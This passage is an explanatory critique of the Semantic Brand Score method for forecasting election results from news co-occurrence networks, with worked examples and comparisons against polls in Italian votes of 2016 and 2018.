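Some later work also replaces the standardisation. *Do media narratives shape foreign ownership?* rescales each part so that the lowest word scores 0 and the highest scores 1, which puts the SBS between 0 and 3. With degree as the measure of diversity, Rossi would have 2.5 and Bianchi 0.5. This avoids negative scores, which are awkward to convert into vote shares, but a single extreme word can set the scale for all the others. The software that Fronzetti Colladon and Grippa describe offers this method and a third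 one, which subtracts the median and divides by the interquartile range, the spread of the middle half of the values. Extreme words affect the third method less, but it fails if more than three quarters of the words lie on no shortest path, because the interquartile range of connectivity is then zero.

### What the network adds to the count

Rossi and Bianchi have the same number of mentions, so counting mentions would predict a tie. The network scores Rossi higher because journalists wrote about Rossi in connection with both taxes and schools, and about Bianchi only in connection with taxes. This difference is useful if voters favour candidates who come up in many contexts. But Bianchi may be running a disciplined campaign on the one issue voters care about, in which case the score penalises a sensible strategy.

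In a network this small, repetition can't make up for a lack of variety. If "bianchi tax" appeared fifty times instead of five, Bianchi would have ten times as many mentions as Rossi and still score −0.84, compared with Rossi's 2.10. Frequent mentions raise a score more in real networks, which have thousands of mostly rare words. A leading candidate's count there can lie dozens of standard deviations above the mean, while no standardised value can exceed 2.24 in a network of six words.

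Articles that do not mention a candidate can also change the candidate's connectivity. The two "school teacher" fragments do not contain Rossi's name, yet without them Rossi's betweenness would fall from 6 to 3, because three of the six pairs involve "teacher". In *Brand Network Booster*, Cancellieri, Didimo and colleagues (2023) point out that a brand's press office can raise prevalence and diversity by getting the name into more articles on more subjects, but improving connectivity requires knowing the paths through the whole network.

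In their analysis of the 2020 Democratic primaries, Fronzetti Colladon and Grippa found that the parts of the score diverged. Of the four leading candidates, Bernie Sanders had the lowest relative connectivity.

The full score does not always predict better than the mention count alone. In the Italian study, it came closer to the result in all four votes at the lead time that worked best, but in some other weeks the count did better. *Do media narratives shape foreign ownership?* makes the same comparison on a much larger set of data, though for a different outcome, the foreign-owned share of 6,232 African firms. A model without any measure of how prominent a theme was in the news explained 38.18% of the variation. Adding the SBS always raised this at least as much as adding a simple keyword count, but the gains were tiny. For coverage of crime, each added 0.12 percentage points. For coverage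 of land, the SBS added 0.03 points and the count added nothing. For workforce skills, the SBS added 0.05 points and the count added 0.01.

The same study offers better evidence that the score identifies what readers would consider central. A human rater read 130 articles for each of thirteen themes and judged whether the theme was central to each article. A rule that called a theme central if its SBS was above the 90th percentile matched the rater's judgement in 92% of cases. That figure is flattering, because a theme is absent from most articles and it is easy to agree on those. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.59. This is respectable, but the test covered business themes, after a language model had filtered out irrelevant passages, and did not involve votes.

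### How far the window and the threshold matter

The window has no natural length, so Fronzetti Colladon chose seven positions based on his data and a stability analysis in the 2018 paper. With a window of one, the program would link only neighbouring words, and Rossi would lose the link to "plan". With a window as long as the article, it would link a candidate to every word in every article that mentions the name, and diversity would largely measure how long those articles are. The illustration in Fronzetti Colladon and colleagues' consumer confidence study uses three positions to keep the picture readable.

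Programs also define a window of seven words differently, so an analyst who wants to reproduce a score needs to know which definition the program used. Some allow two words to be up to seven positions apart, while others count both end words as part of the seven, which limits the distance to six.

The pruning threshold can matter even more. Suppose the analyst in the Rossi example deletes links with a weight below 3 instead of 2. The links between "rossi" and "school" and between "school" and "teacher" disappear, so Rossi no longer connects two parts of the network, and Rossi's betweenness drops from 6 to 0. If all six words stay in the averages, Rossi's SBS falls from 3.00 to 0.42 and Bianchi's rises from −1.92 to −0.48. Rossi still scores higher, but the gap shrinks from 4.92 points to 0.90.

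A real network has many alternative paths, so it will rarely change that much. Still, the effect of a fixed threshold depends on the size of the corpus. A week of the first-round campaign in Rome supplied about 490 articles, and a week of the referendum campaign about 2,000. In the smaller corpus, a meaningful association may well occur only once, so pruning removes it. In the larger one, many accidental pairs occur twice and stay.

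Pruning also affects minor candidates the most. A candidate with ten mentions, each in a different context, may lose every link and have a degree of zero but still have a prevalence of ten. A sensible check is to repeat the calculation with windows of five, seven and ten and thresholds of two, three and five. If the front-runner changes between settings, the result depends more on the settings than on the news.

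### Equal weights

The SBS adds the three parts with equal weights, so one standard deviation of any part counts the same. No theory of voting implies equal weights, and Fronzetti Colladon did not estimate the weights from election results. Four votes would have been far too few for that. He reports that other ways of combining the parts, such as the geometric mean, produced worse forecasts. That is a practical reason to use the sum, but it means he judged the formula partly by the results it was supposed to predict.

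The parts have equal weights but unequal influence, as the scores from the second round in Rome show. In that round, Virginia Raggi of the Five Star Movement faced Roberto Giachetti of the Democratic Party.

| | Prevalence | Diversity | Connectivity | SBS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raggi | 28.74 | 14.87 | 16.03 | 59.64 |
| Giachetti | 15.90 | 10.30 | 3.76 | 29.95 |
| Ratio | 1.8 | 1.4 | 4.3 | 2.0 |

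Prevalence makes up about half of each candidate's total score. Connectivity makes up over a quarter of Raggi's score but only an eighth of Giachetti's. Diversity accounts for 15% of the gap between them. The race would look moderately close on diversity alone, but connectivity alone would put Raggi far ahead. Doubling the weight of connectivity would raise the overall ratio from 2.0 to about 2.2.

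The parts of the score also overlap. Each mention of a name can link it to at most fourteen neighbouring words, seven on each side, so a name with few mentions can't have many links. A name with many links has more chances to lie on a shortest path. Adding the parts therefore counts frequency more than once. In the African study, models using prevalence, diversity or connectivity alone explained between 38.32% and 38.36% of the variation, so the three measures were practically interchangeable for that purpose.

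The sum still has some merit. In the referendum, prevalence and diversity both overstated the Yes vote and connectivity understated it, so the errors partly cancelled. The most accurate part also varied between votes and between weeks, and nobody could have known in advance which to trust. Equal weights are a reasonable default when the data can't support anything better. Reporting the three parts alongside the total takes almost no extra work and lets readers see whether the parts agree.

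### Computing cost

Prevalence takes one pass through the text, and degree takes one pass through the list of links. Fronzetti Colladon and Naldi's version of diversity needs only the degrees of a word's neighbours, so it is also fast. Connectivity is the slowest to compute, because the program has to search for the shortest paths from every word in turn. Fronzetti Colladon used an efficient algorithm that Ulrik Brandes published in 2001, but even so, doubling both the number of words and the number of links roughly quadruples the work.

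This is one practical reason for stemming, pruning and reading only the start of each article, all of which make the network smaller. The consumer confidence study covered more than 1.8 million articles, and its team built the networks on the CRESCO computing facility of ENEA, an Italian public research agency. A week of city election news takes much less computing. If a corpus is too big for the computer, the analyst can estimate betweenness by searching from a random sample of words, which adds some noise to the scores.

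### Merging all the names for one person

The program has to merge the different forms of a name before it builds the network. Suppose the candidate in the Rossi example is Mario Rossi, and the two fragments about schools say "mario school" instead of "rossi school". Without merging, the network splits in two. "Rossi" has three mentions and "mario" has two, and both have a betweenness of zero because neither name connects the story about taxes with the story about schools. Adding the two nodes' scores afterwards would still give a betweenness of zero. Merging the names first restores the betweenness of 6.

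A replacement list works when the analyst knows every form of a name and nobody else shares any of them. Entity linking automates the task and uses context to tell apart people who share a name. The software first finds text that looks like a name. It then looks up possible matches in a database such as Wikidata, a sister project of Wikipedia, and compares the surrounding words with the information on each match. It replaces the name with the identifier of the best match. In American news from 2012, "Clinton" might mean Bill, the former president, or Hillary, the secretary of state. If the sentence also mentions a visit to a foreign ministry, the software should rank Hillary higher.

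*Do media narratives shape foreign ownership?* used a simpler method, close to entity linking, to identify places. Its researchers used Wikidata to build a dictionary of the cities in each African region and their alternative spellings, so that Fès, Fez and Fes all counted as the same place. They checked 200 random matches by hand and found 191 correct (95.5%). Most of the nine errors came from ambiguous names or names that overlapped with other words. The check did not count the mentions that the dictionary missed, which matter just as much as wrong matches for a candidate with an unusual nickname.

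Entity linking does not normally catch references such as "the mayor" or "she". Linking those to a person is a separate task called coreference resolution. It would raise every candidate's count, but not equally, because journalists can use an incumbent's title in place of the name, while a challenger often has no title. Mistakes at this stage are harder to see than a gap in a replacement list, so the analyst should check a random sample by hand here too.

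### Links that record support and opposition

Even with perfect name matching, a link in a co-occurrence network shows only that two words appeared near each other. Sudhahar, Veltri and Cristianini (2015) built a different kind of network from 130,213 news articles on the 2012 American presidential election. Their software parsed each sentence and extracted triplets of subject, verb and object. The project page, *Automated analysis of the US presidential elections using Big Data*, gives "Obama criticised Romney" as an example and reports that the articles came from 719 news outlets.

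The network's nodes are people, parties and issues. Each link records support or opposition and has a direction, so Obama criticising Romney differs from Romney criticising Obama.

Sudhahar and colleagues then applied graph partitioning, which divides a network into groups according to its pattern of links. This easily separated the Republican and Democratic camps. It was a good test of the method because most of the politicians' allegiances were already known. The partition also let the researchers assign less obvious people and topics to a camp. Within the Democratic camp, Clinton was more central than Joe Biden, the sitting vice-president. The Republican Party was the most divisive subject in the campaign. The media portrayed it more negatively than the Democrats, and reported positive statements about the Democrats more often.

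The economy and rights dominated the coverage. The University of Bristol's *How big data can be used to understand major events* adds that Obama's defence of his economic record was a major issue, and that the two camps were most divided over tax breaks, the economy and gay marriage. Semantic Brand Scores could not have produced these findings, because they would show that "Romney" and "tax" were both important but not who supported what.

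Triplets give more detail than a co-occurrence network but use less of the text. The network uses every mention of a name, whereas a triplet requires a sentence in which one party does something to another and a parser that analyzes it correctly. A headline such as "Romney in Ohio" adds to a candidate's SBS but yields no triplet because it has no verb.

Sudhahar and colleagues did not forecast vote shares, and their network gives no direct way to do so. It shows which side an actor is on and who opposes whom, but a camp with many prominent members in the news can have few voters. Veltri described the aim, in the University of Leicester's *Understanding election coverage using Big data*, as making sense of an election's "alliances, endorsements and inconsistencies among actors and issues". Obama's party had the more favourable coverage and he won, but one election is not enough to test a forecasting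 method.

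## Turning scores into vote shares

A Semantic Brand Score is not a percentage of anything. To get a forecast, Fronzetti Colladon divides each candidate's score by the sum of the scores of all the candidates he compares:

Score share(i) = SBS(i) / (SBS(1) + SBS(2) + … + SBS(n))

In the second round in Rome in 2016, Raggi scored 59.64 and Giachetti 29.95. The scores add up to 89.59, so Raggi's score share is 59.64 / 89.59 = 66.57% and Giachetti's is 33.43%. Raggi won 67.15% of the vote.

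The formula has no parameters estimated from earlier elections, so an analyst can use it in a country with no record of text forecasts. But the analyst must assume that votes are proportional to scores, so a candidate with twice another's score gets twice the votes.

### Leaving out small parties

The formula divides the whole vote among the candidates on the analyst's list. For the first round in Rome, Fronzetti Colladon compared only four candidates. None of the others won more than 4.5%. The four won 91.79% between them, so he divided each one's result by that total to make it comparable with the forecast. This raised Raggi's result from 35.26% to 38.41%. For the 2018 general election, he dropped the parties that won less than 3% and rescaled the other results in the same way.

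The first-round forecast for Raggi was 35.19%, which should be compared with her adjusted share of 38.41%, a miss of 3.22 points. Without the adjustment, the forecast looks almost perfect, because her official share was 35.26%.

The 91.79% is known only after the vote, so an analyst who wants to forecast Raggi's share of all votes has to assume a total for the minor candidates. Assuming 8% gives a forecast of 35.19% × 0.92 = 32.4%, and assuming 15% gives 29.9%. The analyst also has to decide in advance which candidates are minor, and polls are the obvious source for both decisions.

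A forecast's accuracy can depend heavily on which parties are included. An earlier paper had found that six German parties' shares of mentions on Twitter came close to their shares of the vote. In response, *Why the Pirate Party Won the German Election of 2009* (Jungherr, Jürgens and Schoen, 2011) tested the same six parties on a separate collection of tweets and found an MAE of 1.51 points. Adding the Pirate Party, which had many supporters online, raised the MAE to more than 9 points. The Pirates received 34.8% of the mentions but about 2% of the vote. The earlier paper gave no rule for excluding them. Jungherr and colleagues argue that if the Pirates were left out because polls showed them far behind, the method depends on polls and is not an independent forecast. At the least, an analyst should publish the list of parties and the rule for choosing them before the vote.

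### A score without a natural zero

Zero on the Celsius scale is set by convention, so 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C. In Fahrenheit the same two temperatures are 68 and 50, and 68 is not twice 50. The psychologist Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, called this an interval scale, on which differences are meaningful but ratios are not. Counts are on a ratio scale, where zero means none, so ten mentions are twice as many as five.

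Standardising turns counts into an interval scale. An SBS of zero represents the average word in the network and doesn't correspond to winning no votes. But the score-share formula relies on ratios, so moving the zero changes the forecast. Adding 10 to both candidates' scores in Rome keeps the gap between them the same but lowers Raggi's forecast to 69.64 / 109.59 = 63.5%, while subtracting 10 from both raises it to 71.3%.

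Not all statisticians accept Stevens's categories as a guide to method. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, criticise their use in designing statistical software, and Stevens himself conceded that technically improper calculations often lead to useful results. But the problem here doesn't depend on the categories, because two analysts who used the same articles and chose different, equally reasonable zero points would publish different forecasts.

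The size of the difference depends on which score would sensibly count as zero. One candidate is the score of a word with no mentions, no links and no shortest paths through it. In the invented example of Rossi and Bianchi, whose scores were 3.00 and −1.92, such a word would score −5.79. In a real network, most words are rare and a few are extremely common, so the standard deviation of each part is usually larger than its mean. If that holds for all three parts, the absent word scores between 0 and −3. Measuring from −3 would lower the Rome forecast from 66.6% to 65.5%. This change of 1.1 points is small, but it is larger than the published forecast's error of 0.58 points, so the forecast's accuracy to within a fraction of a point deserves little weight.

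The effect is small in Rome because both candidates scored far above the average word. When one candidate scores below the average, the formula gives impossible shares. It gives Rossi 3.00 / (3.00 − 1.92), or about 278% of the vote, and Bianchi −178%.

In a real election, the choice of zero point affects minor candidates' shares the most. Suppose three candidates score 40, 30 and 1, which gives them shares of 56.3%, 42.3% and 1.4%. If the zero point moves so that every score rises by two, the front-runner loses less than two percentage points, while the minor candidate's share nearly triples to 3.9%. If the minor candidate scores −1 instead of 1, their forecast share is negative.

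Small corpora cause problems for a related reason. In a network of N words, no standardised value can exceed √(N − 1), so candidates' scores can't rise as far above the average in a smaller network, and a shift in the zero matters more. Even a national contest can supply little text. Cancellieri and colleagues had 508 articles after filtering for the week before Super Tuesday in 2020, when many American states held their presidential primaries.

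### What the formula assumes about rivals

Marketing researchers have used the same formula for decades to predict market shares. *Understanding Market Shares*, a chapter of a marketing textbook, lists the assumptions that David Bell, Ralph Keeney and John Little used to derive it in 1975. Each brand has an "attraction" that is never negative, a brand with zero attraction has no sales, and two brands with equal attraction have equal shares. The SBS satisfies the last of these conditions but can violate the first two.

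The remaining assumption is that when one brand's attraction changes, the effect on a given rival does not depend on which brand changed. As a result, a brand that gains takes the same percentage of every rival's share. *Describing Markets and Competition*, another chapter of the textbook, calls this pattern peculiar and says it does not fit real markets. It does not fit elections either. If Matteo Salvini's score had risen in 2018, the formula would have cut the forecast for Silvio Berlusconi, his ally on the right, by the same percentage as the forecast for Pietro Grasso on the left. But a voter drawn to Salvini was surely more likely to come from Berlusconi than from Grasso.

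### Conversions that never go negative

The simplest fix is to use counts, which have a true zero. Fronzetti Colladon and Grippa's software reports raw scores as well as standardised ones, so this takes no extra work. The analyst can convert mentions alone into shares, or compute a share for each of the three parts and average them. The analyst can also divide each part by its standard deviation without subtracting the mean, which puts the parts on a common scale and leaves zero unchanged.

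Min-max scaling, the 0-to-1 rescaling used in the African study, also rules out negative shares. Its zero is the least prominent word in the corpus, which in a large corpus is close to being absent. Its drawback is still its sensitivity to a single extreme word. (Scaling by the median and interquartile range does not help, because scores below the median are still negative.)

None of these conversions needs data from past elections. But they disagree widely about Rossi and Bianchi:

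| Conversion | Rossi | Bianchi |
|---|---|---|
| Standardised SBS | 278% | −178% |
| Min-max scaling | 83% | 17% |
| Average of the three raw shares | 75% | 25% |
| Parts divided by their standard deviations | 69% | 31% |
| Mentions only | 50% | 50% |

A network of six words exaggerates the differences, but the conversions in the last four rows are all defensible. Their results range from a tie to a landslide, so an analyst who tries several conversions after the vote and reports the best one has learned very little.

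A rule for turning scores into vote shares can be accurate by coincidence. In *Describing Markets and Competition*, Lee Cooper and Masao Nakanishi proposed a way to make standardised scores positive. A score z at or above the average becomes √(1 + z²), and one below it becomes 1/√(1 + z²). They standardise across the competitors only, so in a two-way race the scores are always +1 and −1, and the leader gets exactly two thirds of the vote regardless of the size of the lead. In Rome, this rule would have missed Raggi's share by 0.48 points, slightly less than the SBS did.

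### Fitting the conversion to past results

Calibration means estimating from data how scores correspond to votes. In its simplest form, the analyst fits a straight line:

Vote share = a + b × score share

The plain formula is the special case in which a is 0 and b is 1. If front-runners regularly get more coverage than votes, the fitted b will be below 1 and will pull their forecasts down. A straight line can still predict a negative share, however, and the shares need not add up to 100%. Marketing researchers avoid both problems with the multinomial logit model:

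Vote share(i) = exp(b × SBS(i)) / Σ exp(b × SBS(j)), summed over all the candidates j

This version also solves the problem of the zero. Adding 10 to every score multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same amount, so the forecast stays the same. But the forecast now depends heavily on b. With b at 1, Raggi would get almost all of the vote. With b at about 0.024, the model reproduces the Rome result, but only because b was fitted to that result. The same value may not suit another election, since scores tend to spread further apart in a bigger network.

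Estimating b reliably requires many elections. The four Italian votes provide only ten vote shares, excluding the last share in each vote because it follows from the others: one each from the referendum and the runoff, three from the first round in Rome and five from the general election. Errors within one election also tend to be correlated, so these ten shares provide less evidence than ten independent observations would.

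A model fitted to a single election may not work for the next, even with plenty of data. Huberty (2013), in *Multi-cycle forecasting of Congressional elections with social media*, trained a model to predict the Democratic vote from two-word phrases in tweets about 313 races for the US House of Representatives in 2010. On 2010 data held back for testing, it picked the right winner in 82% of Democratic-held districts, where picking the incumbent party would have been right in 69%. Huberty then published forecasts before the 2012 election. In Democratic-held districts the model was right 86% of the time, but picking the incumbent party would have been right 90% of the time. The phrases that identified incumbents still helped predict results, while those about the issues of 2010 did not. Huberty's model used tweets and phrases, not news and networks, but a value of b fitted to one Italian campaign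 could go out of date in the same way.

Another risk is that other predictors added to a regression may account for most of its accuracy. Good Authority's *No, you can't predict US congressional election outcomes with tweet shares* examined a claim of 404 correct predictions out of 406 based on candidates' shares of tweets. The relationship between tweets and margins of victory looked fairly weak. The article suggests that the high success rate came from using a fuller model, which included whether a Republican incumbent was running, and from testing it on the same races used to fit it.

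Where past elections are scarce, analysts can use polls to correct the scores. If a candidate's score share has been about ten points above the polls every week, they can subtract ten points once the polling blackout begins. That could help with a candidate like Berlusconi, whose media companies brought him coverage that did not turn into votes. Fronzetti Colladon suggests adjusting for media tycoons but does not say how. Subtracting the gap assumes that the polls are right and that the gap will last, and the estimate of the gap rests on few observations. For both the first round in Rome and the general election, polls were available in only six of the weeks he analyzed.

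### Putting a margin of error on the forecast

The Italian forecasts are single numbers without margins of error. Pollsters can calculate a margin of error because they sample people at random, but the articles were not a random sample. There is also no standard formula for the uncertainty in a betweenness score.

A resampling method called the bootstrap can partly measure the uncertainty in these shares. Suppose a week's corpus contains 1,000 articles. The program draws 1,000 of them at random, putting each one back before drawing the next, so some articles appear more than once and about 37% don't appear at all. It builds a new network from this sample, computes the score shares, and repeats the process 1,000 times. The middle 95% of each candidate's shares forms an interval. To judge a lead, the program should record the gap between the two candidates in each round, because their intervals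 can overlap even when one candidate is ahead in almost every round.

*Declining Modularity of Intellectual Bases During the Emergence of Research Areas* (Nakajima, Sasaki and Aida, 2026) studies networks that link two scientific papers whenever a third paper cites both. Nakajima and colleagues resampled the citing papers 1,000 times and measured how sharply each new network divided into communities. They describe their 95% interval only as the sensitivity of the measure to the set of papers, and an interval around a score share should be described the same way.

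With word networks, resampling the articles also adds many links that the original network left out. In each round, about 26% of the articles are drawn at least twice, so every chance pair of words in them reaches the weight of 2 that protects a link from pruning. Centrality causes difficulties even without pruning. Epskamp, Borsboom and Fried (2016), in *Estimating Psychological Networks and their Accuracy*, found that the ordinary bootstrap gives biased results for it. They recommend dropping a random part of the data, without drawing anything twice, and checking whether the ranking stays much the same.

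Epskamp and colleagues tried this on a network of symptoms reported by 359 women with post-traumatic stress. They measured what share of the women they could leave out and still have a 95% probability that the new centralities correlated at 0.7 or more with the originals. The share was 44% for the total weight of a symptom's links but only 5% for betweenness, far below the 25% they consider the minimum. Their links are estimated correlations rather than counts, so these percentages do not apply to news networks. But connectivity is still the part of the SBS to check first, because it is based on betweenness.

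The width of the interval also depends on how the program resamples. *Snowboot (2019)* uses as an example a network of 112 nouns and adjectives from *David Copperfield*, in which 6.8% of the possible links exist. One bootstrap method gave an interval of 5.5% to 8.6% for that share, and another gave a wider one. For news, the main decision is what to treat as one unit. If fifty sites carry the same agency report, the program should draw or drop all fifty together, because treating them as separate evidence makes the interval too narrow.

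Even a well-made interval covers only random variation in which articles appeared. It doesn't account for missing newspapers, the choice of window and conversion formula, voters who change their minds late, or, most importantly, the possibility that coverage does not match votes. The 2018 forecast for Berlusconi's party was almost 12 points too high, and resampling would not have revealed the error because every resampled corpus would have contained the same excess coverage of Berlusconi. Only a margin based on past forecast errors would include such errors, and four votes are too few to calculate one.

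### Votes and seats

Vote shares decide a referendum or a runoff, but the result of a parliamentary election also depends on where the votes are. If each district's seat goes to the candidate with the most votes, a party with 20% in every district may win no seats, while one whose 20% is concentrated in a single region may win dozens. Italy filled more than a third of the seats in its lower house this way in 2018. A score computed from national news doesn't include where each party's supporters are, so turning it into seats requires a separate model of how that support is distributed. Fronzetti Colladon mentions a forecast of the 2015 British election from Twitter that ranked the top three parties correctly but predicted their seats inaccurately.

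## How the forecasts compared with results and with polls

Fronzetti Colladon applied the plain score-share formula to all four Italian votes and compared each forecast with the official result and with the last polls before the blackout. He took the poll figures from a government website where pollsters in Italy have to register political polls, and averaged them when a week had more than one poll.

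| Vote | Options compared | Last articles used | Age of last polls | SBS error (points) | Poll error (points) | SBS error (%) | Poll error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Referendum, 4 December 2016 | 2 | A week before | 2 weeks | 1.60 | 6.45 | 3.91 | 15.76 |
| Rome first round, 5 June 2016 | 4 | A week before | 2 weeks | 3.00 | 4.05 | 14.75 | 21.95 |
| Rome second round, 19 June 2016 | 2 | The day before | About 4 weeks | 0.58 | 10.26 | 0.87 | 15.27 |
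| General election, 4 March 2018 | 6 | A week before | 2 weeks | 3.97 | 3.36 | 19.76 | 25.63 |

The errors are the MAE and the MAPE for the votes with four and six options. For the other two votes, they are the gaps for Yes and for Virginia Raggi.

The text forecast had a lower percentage error than the polls in all four votes. Its error in percentage points was lower in three of them but higher in the general election. Grippa and Fronzetti Colladon (2020), in *Brand Intelligence Analytics for the 2020 US Democratic Presidential Primaries*, later summed up the study as "achieving lower errors than polls in four electoral events", which is true only of the percentage error.

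### The referendum and the second round in Rome

A week before the referendum, the text forecast put the Yes vote at 42.5%. The last polls put it at 47.35%, and the actual result was 40.9%. Both predicted a victory for No. The text forecast implied a margin of 15 points and the polls a margin of about 5, and No won by 18.

The age of the polls does not explain this difference. Two weeks before the vote, when the last polls came out, the text forecast was 43.9%. That was 3 points too high, less than half the polls' error. This result is probably the study's best evidence for the method. The main doubt, which applies to all the referendum scores, is that everyday uses of the word *no* may have raised the winning side's score.

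The forecast also depended on leaving out Matteo Renzi. His name scored higher than either Yes or No for most of the campaign, largely because he had linked the outcome to his own possible resignation. The formula does not specify which names count toward each side, and an analyst could reasonably have treated coverage of Renzi as coverage of Yes, since he was its chief advocate. In any week when his score was higher than the score for No, adding it to the score for Yes would have produced a forecast of a Yes victory.

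Raggi won 67.15% of the vote in the second round in Rome. The text forecast gave her 66.57%, while the last polls gave her 56.89%, more than ten points too low. The comparison is hardly fair, because pollsters had asked voters to choose between Raggi and Roberto Giachetti about two weeks before the first round, when that contest was still hypothetical.

The first-round result suggests those polls were reasonable when taken. Raggi won 35.26% and Giachetti 24.91%, so she had 58.6% of their combined vote, less than two points from the poll figure. About 40% of voters had chosen somebody else and then had to pick one of the two finalists or not vote. Much of Raggi's later gain may have come from them. Only a poll taken between the rounds could have measured this, and the blackout covered that entire period.

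The text forecast used everything published between the rounds, up to the day before the vote. Its accuracy is impressive, but it doesn't show that text is better than an equally recent poll.

### Four candidates in Rome, six parties in the general election

The forecast for the first round in Rome put all four candidates in the right order. It underestimated Raggi by 3.2 points and Giorgia Meloni by 2.8, and overestimated Giachetti by 2.6 and Alfio Marchini by 3.5. The errors were moderate and fairly similar in size, so no single candidate accounts for most of the average error.

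The general election was different. The results in the table below are adjusted for the small parties that Fronzetti Colladon left out. The last two columns are recalculated without Silvio Berlusconi's party, Forza Italia, in either the forecast or the result.

| Party | Result | Forecast | Result without Forza Italia | Forecast without Forza Italia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five Star Movement | 36.09% | 26.26% | 42.7% | 36.1% |
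| Democratic Party | 20.69% | 19.74% | 24.5% | 27.1% |
| League | 19.19% | 18.13% | 22.7% | 24.9% |
| Forza Italia | 15.48% | 27.26% | | |
| Brothers of Italy | 4.81% | 4.73% | 5.7% | 6.5% |
| Free and Equal | 3.75% | 3.87% | 4.4% | 5.3% |

The forecast ranked Forza Italia first, but the party finished fourth. The forecast put the three parties that finished ahead of Forza Italia in the right order, but each one place too low.

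Two parties account for about nine tenths of the total error. The forecast was 11.8 points too high for Forza Italia and 9.8 too low for the Five Star Movement. Fronzetti Colladon attributes the larger errors to Berlusconi's greater exposure in online news. The other four forecasts were within about a point of the result, and the two for the smallest parties were within 0.13 points.

Those four forecasts are less impressive than they look. The shares have to add up to 100%, so Forza Italia's excess had to come out of other parties' shares, and by chance most of it came out of the Five Star Movement's. With Forza Italia removed, the forecast for the Democratic Party goes from about one point too low to 2.7 points too high, and the error for Free and Equal rises from 3% to 20% of its result. The Five Star Movement is still 6.6 points too low, even though its score included mentions of its founder,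 Beppe Grillo, as well as its leader. Berlusconi's exposure is therefore only part of the explanation. Relative to its vote, the Five Star Movement also got less coverage than the parties that had no media empire.

The text forecast beat the polls only on mean absolute percentage error (MAPE), which gives small parties as much influence as large ones. The polls' average error was smaller in percentage points but larger as a percentage of each party's vote share, which suggests that their errors were relatively large for the smaller parties. The text forecast had almost no error for those parties, partly by luck.

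Fronzetti Colladon also tried scoring the parties' names instead of their leaders' names, and scoring both together. Neither improved the forecast, and scoring leaders was much more accurate than scoring parties.

### Comparing text and polls from the same week

The summary table compares a week-old text forecast with two-week-old polls. This is realistic for someone forecasting during the blackout, who has no newer polls, but it is a poor way to find out whether text or polls measure support better. The weekly errors allow a more even comparison for the two votes with several options. The table gives these errors as MAE in percentage points, and week 0 ends the day before the vote.

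| Weeks before the vote | Rome: polls | Rome: SBS | Rome: mentions only | 2018: polls | 2018: SBS | 2018: mentions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2.10 | 12.36 | 10.41 | | | |
| 7 | | 10.29 | 9.41 | 3.49 | 7.06 | 7.55 |
| 6 | 2.90 | 13.90 | 13.33 | 3.74 | 2.50 | 2.31 |
| 5 | 2.82 | 20.14 | 17.52 | 3.68 | 5.07 | 5.64 |
| 4 | 4.62 | 10.70 | 8.93 | 3.58 | 4.10 | 4.04 |
| 3 | 4.30 | 12.12 | 11.90 | 3.38 | 5.95 | 5.38 |
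| 2 | 4.05 | 5.62 | 6.41 | 3.36 | 5.73 | 5.66 |
| 1 | | 3.00 | 4.29 | | 3.97 | 4.35 |
| 0 | | 5.49 | 5.68 | | 4.22 | 3.86 |

Polls and text forecasts are both available for twelve of these weeks, six in each campaign. The polls had the smaller MAE in eleven of the twelve and the smaller MAPE in ten. Two weeks before the vote, the last date with both, the polls were closer to the results by about 1.6 points in Rome and 2.4 points in the general election.

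Newer polls might have done better, but the Rome figures give some reason for doubt. The average error of the polls there rose from 2.10 points eight weeks before the vote to 4.05 points two weeks before. The polls from eight weeks before were closer to the result than even the best text forecast, which was made one week before the vote. Being closer than the last polls was therefore a less demanding test in Rome than it sounds, though nobody could have known at the time that the oldest polls were the most accurate.

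Fronzetti Colladon acknowledges most of this. He writes that he did not set out to show that the SBS is better than polls, that the polls' errors were often lower in the weeks when polls were available, and that the comparison would be fairer without the ban. He claims that the text signal "complements vote intention polls", especially during the blackout. The weekly figures fit that claim much better than they fit the later summary about lower errors in four elections. But they don't establish it, because he never tested whether combining the two sources was more accurate than using polls alone.

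### How much the errors change from week to week

Five weeks before the first round in Rome, the SBS forecast had an average error of 20.14 points. The errors for the four candidates add up to about 80 points, and each misplaced point counts twice, so the forecast gave roughly 40% of the vote to the wrong candidates. Giving every candidate a quarter of the vote would have produced an average error of 7.8 points, and the SBS forecast did worse than that in six of the nine weeks.

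The forecast error fell from 12.12 points three weeks before the vote to 5.62 and then 3.00, before rising to 5.49 in the final week. The polls' error stayed between 2.10 and 4.62 points while polls were available. Voters in Rome may have changed their minds a little that spring, but surely not enough to explain swings this large, so most of the movement must have come from the news.

In the general election the text forecasts were steadier, with errors between 2.50 and 7.06 points. The larger corpus may have helped. The main parties' scores varied more from week to week than those of the minor parties, and this variation could add the most points to a forecast's error.

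Fronzetti Colladon concludes that the method forecasts best one week before a vote. He says this does not seem to be a coincidence, since forecasts were worse both earlier and in the final week in all the case studies. The evidence is weaker than he suggests, because he identified the best week only after the results were known. The study also gives no weekly forecasts for the second round in Rome, so at most three votes support the pattern. In the general election, the pattern holds for the MAPE but not for the MAE, which was lowest six weeks before the vote. The forecast from the final week of that campaign was also only 0.25 points worse than the one from the week before.

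He offers several explanations, all of which he calls untested or hypothetical. One is that articles take time to appear in search results and reach more voters, so those from the final week have less effect. Another is that while polls are available, newspapers report the campaign as a horse race and may favour exciting poll results over typical ones. Once the blackout stops the publication of polls, coverage may reflect the parties' standing with less of this noise.

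The blackout explanation fits the figures badly. Forecasts were worse in the final week, which also fell within the blackout. In Rome, the error fell most in the weeks of 2 to 8 May and 16 to 22 May, but the blackout did not begin until about 21 May. The idea about search results does predict a weaker final week. To test it, a researcher would need to know when people read each article, and Fronzetti Colladon notes that he had no web traffic data.

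A forecaster who used only the articles from the second-to-last week would be ignoring the newest information because of a pattern in three votes. Using the final week instead would have made the forecast 2.5 points less accurate in Rome and only slightly less accurate in 2018. Publishing both forecasts is more honest, since the gap between them gives readers some idea of how unstable the signal is.

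### What the network adds to counting mentions

Prevalence is a count of mentions, so it needs no network. If prevalence alone forecast results as well as the full score, an analyst could skip the windows, the pruning and the search for shortest paths. Fronzetti Colladon computed a separate forecast from each part of the score, with the following errors in percentage points.

| Vote | Prevalence | Diversity | Connectivity | SBS |
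|---|---|---|---|---|
| Referendum | 4.31 | 8.23 | 10.13 | 1.60 |
| Rome first round | 4.29 | 3.03 | 6.24 | 3.00 |
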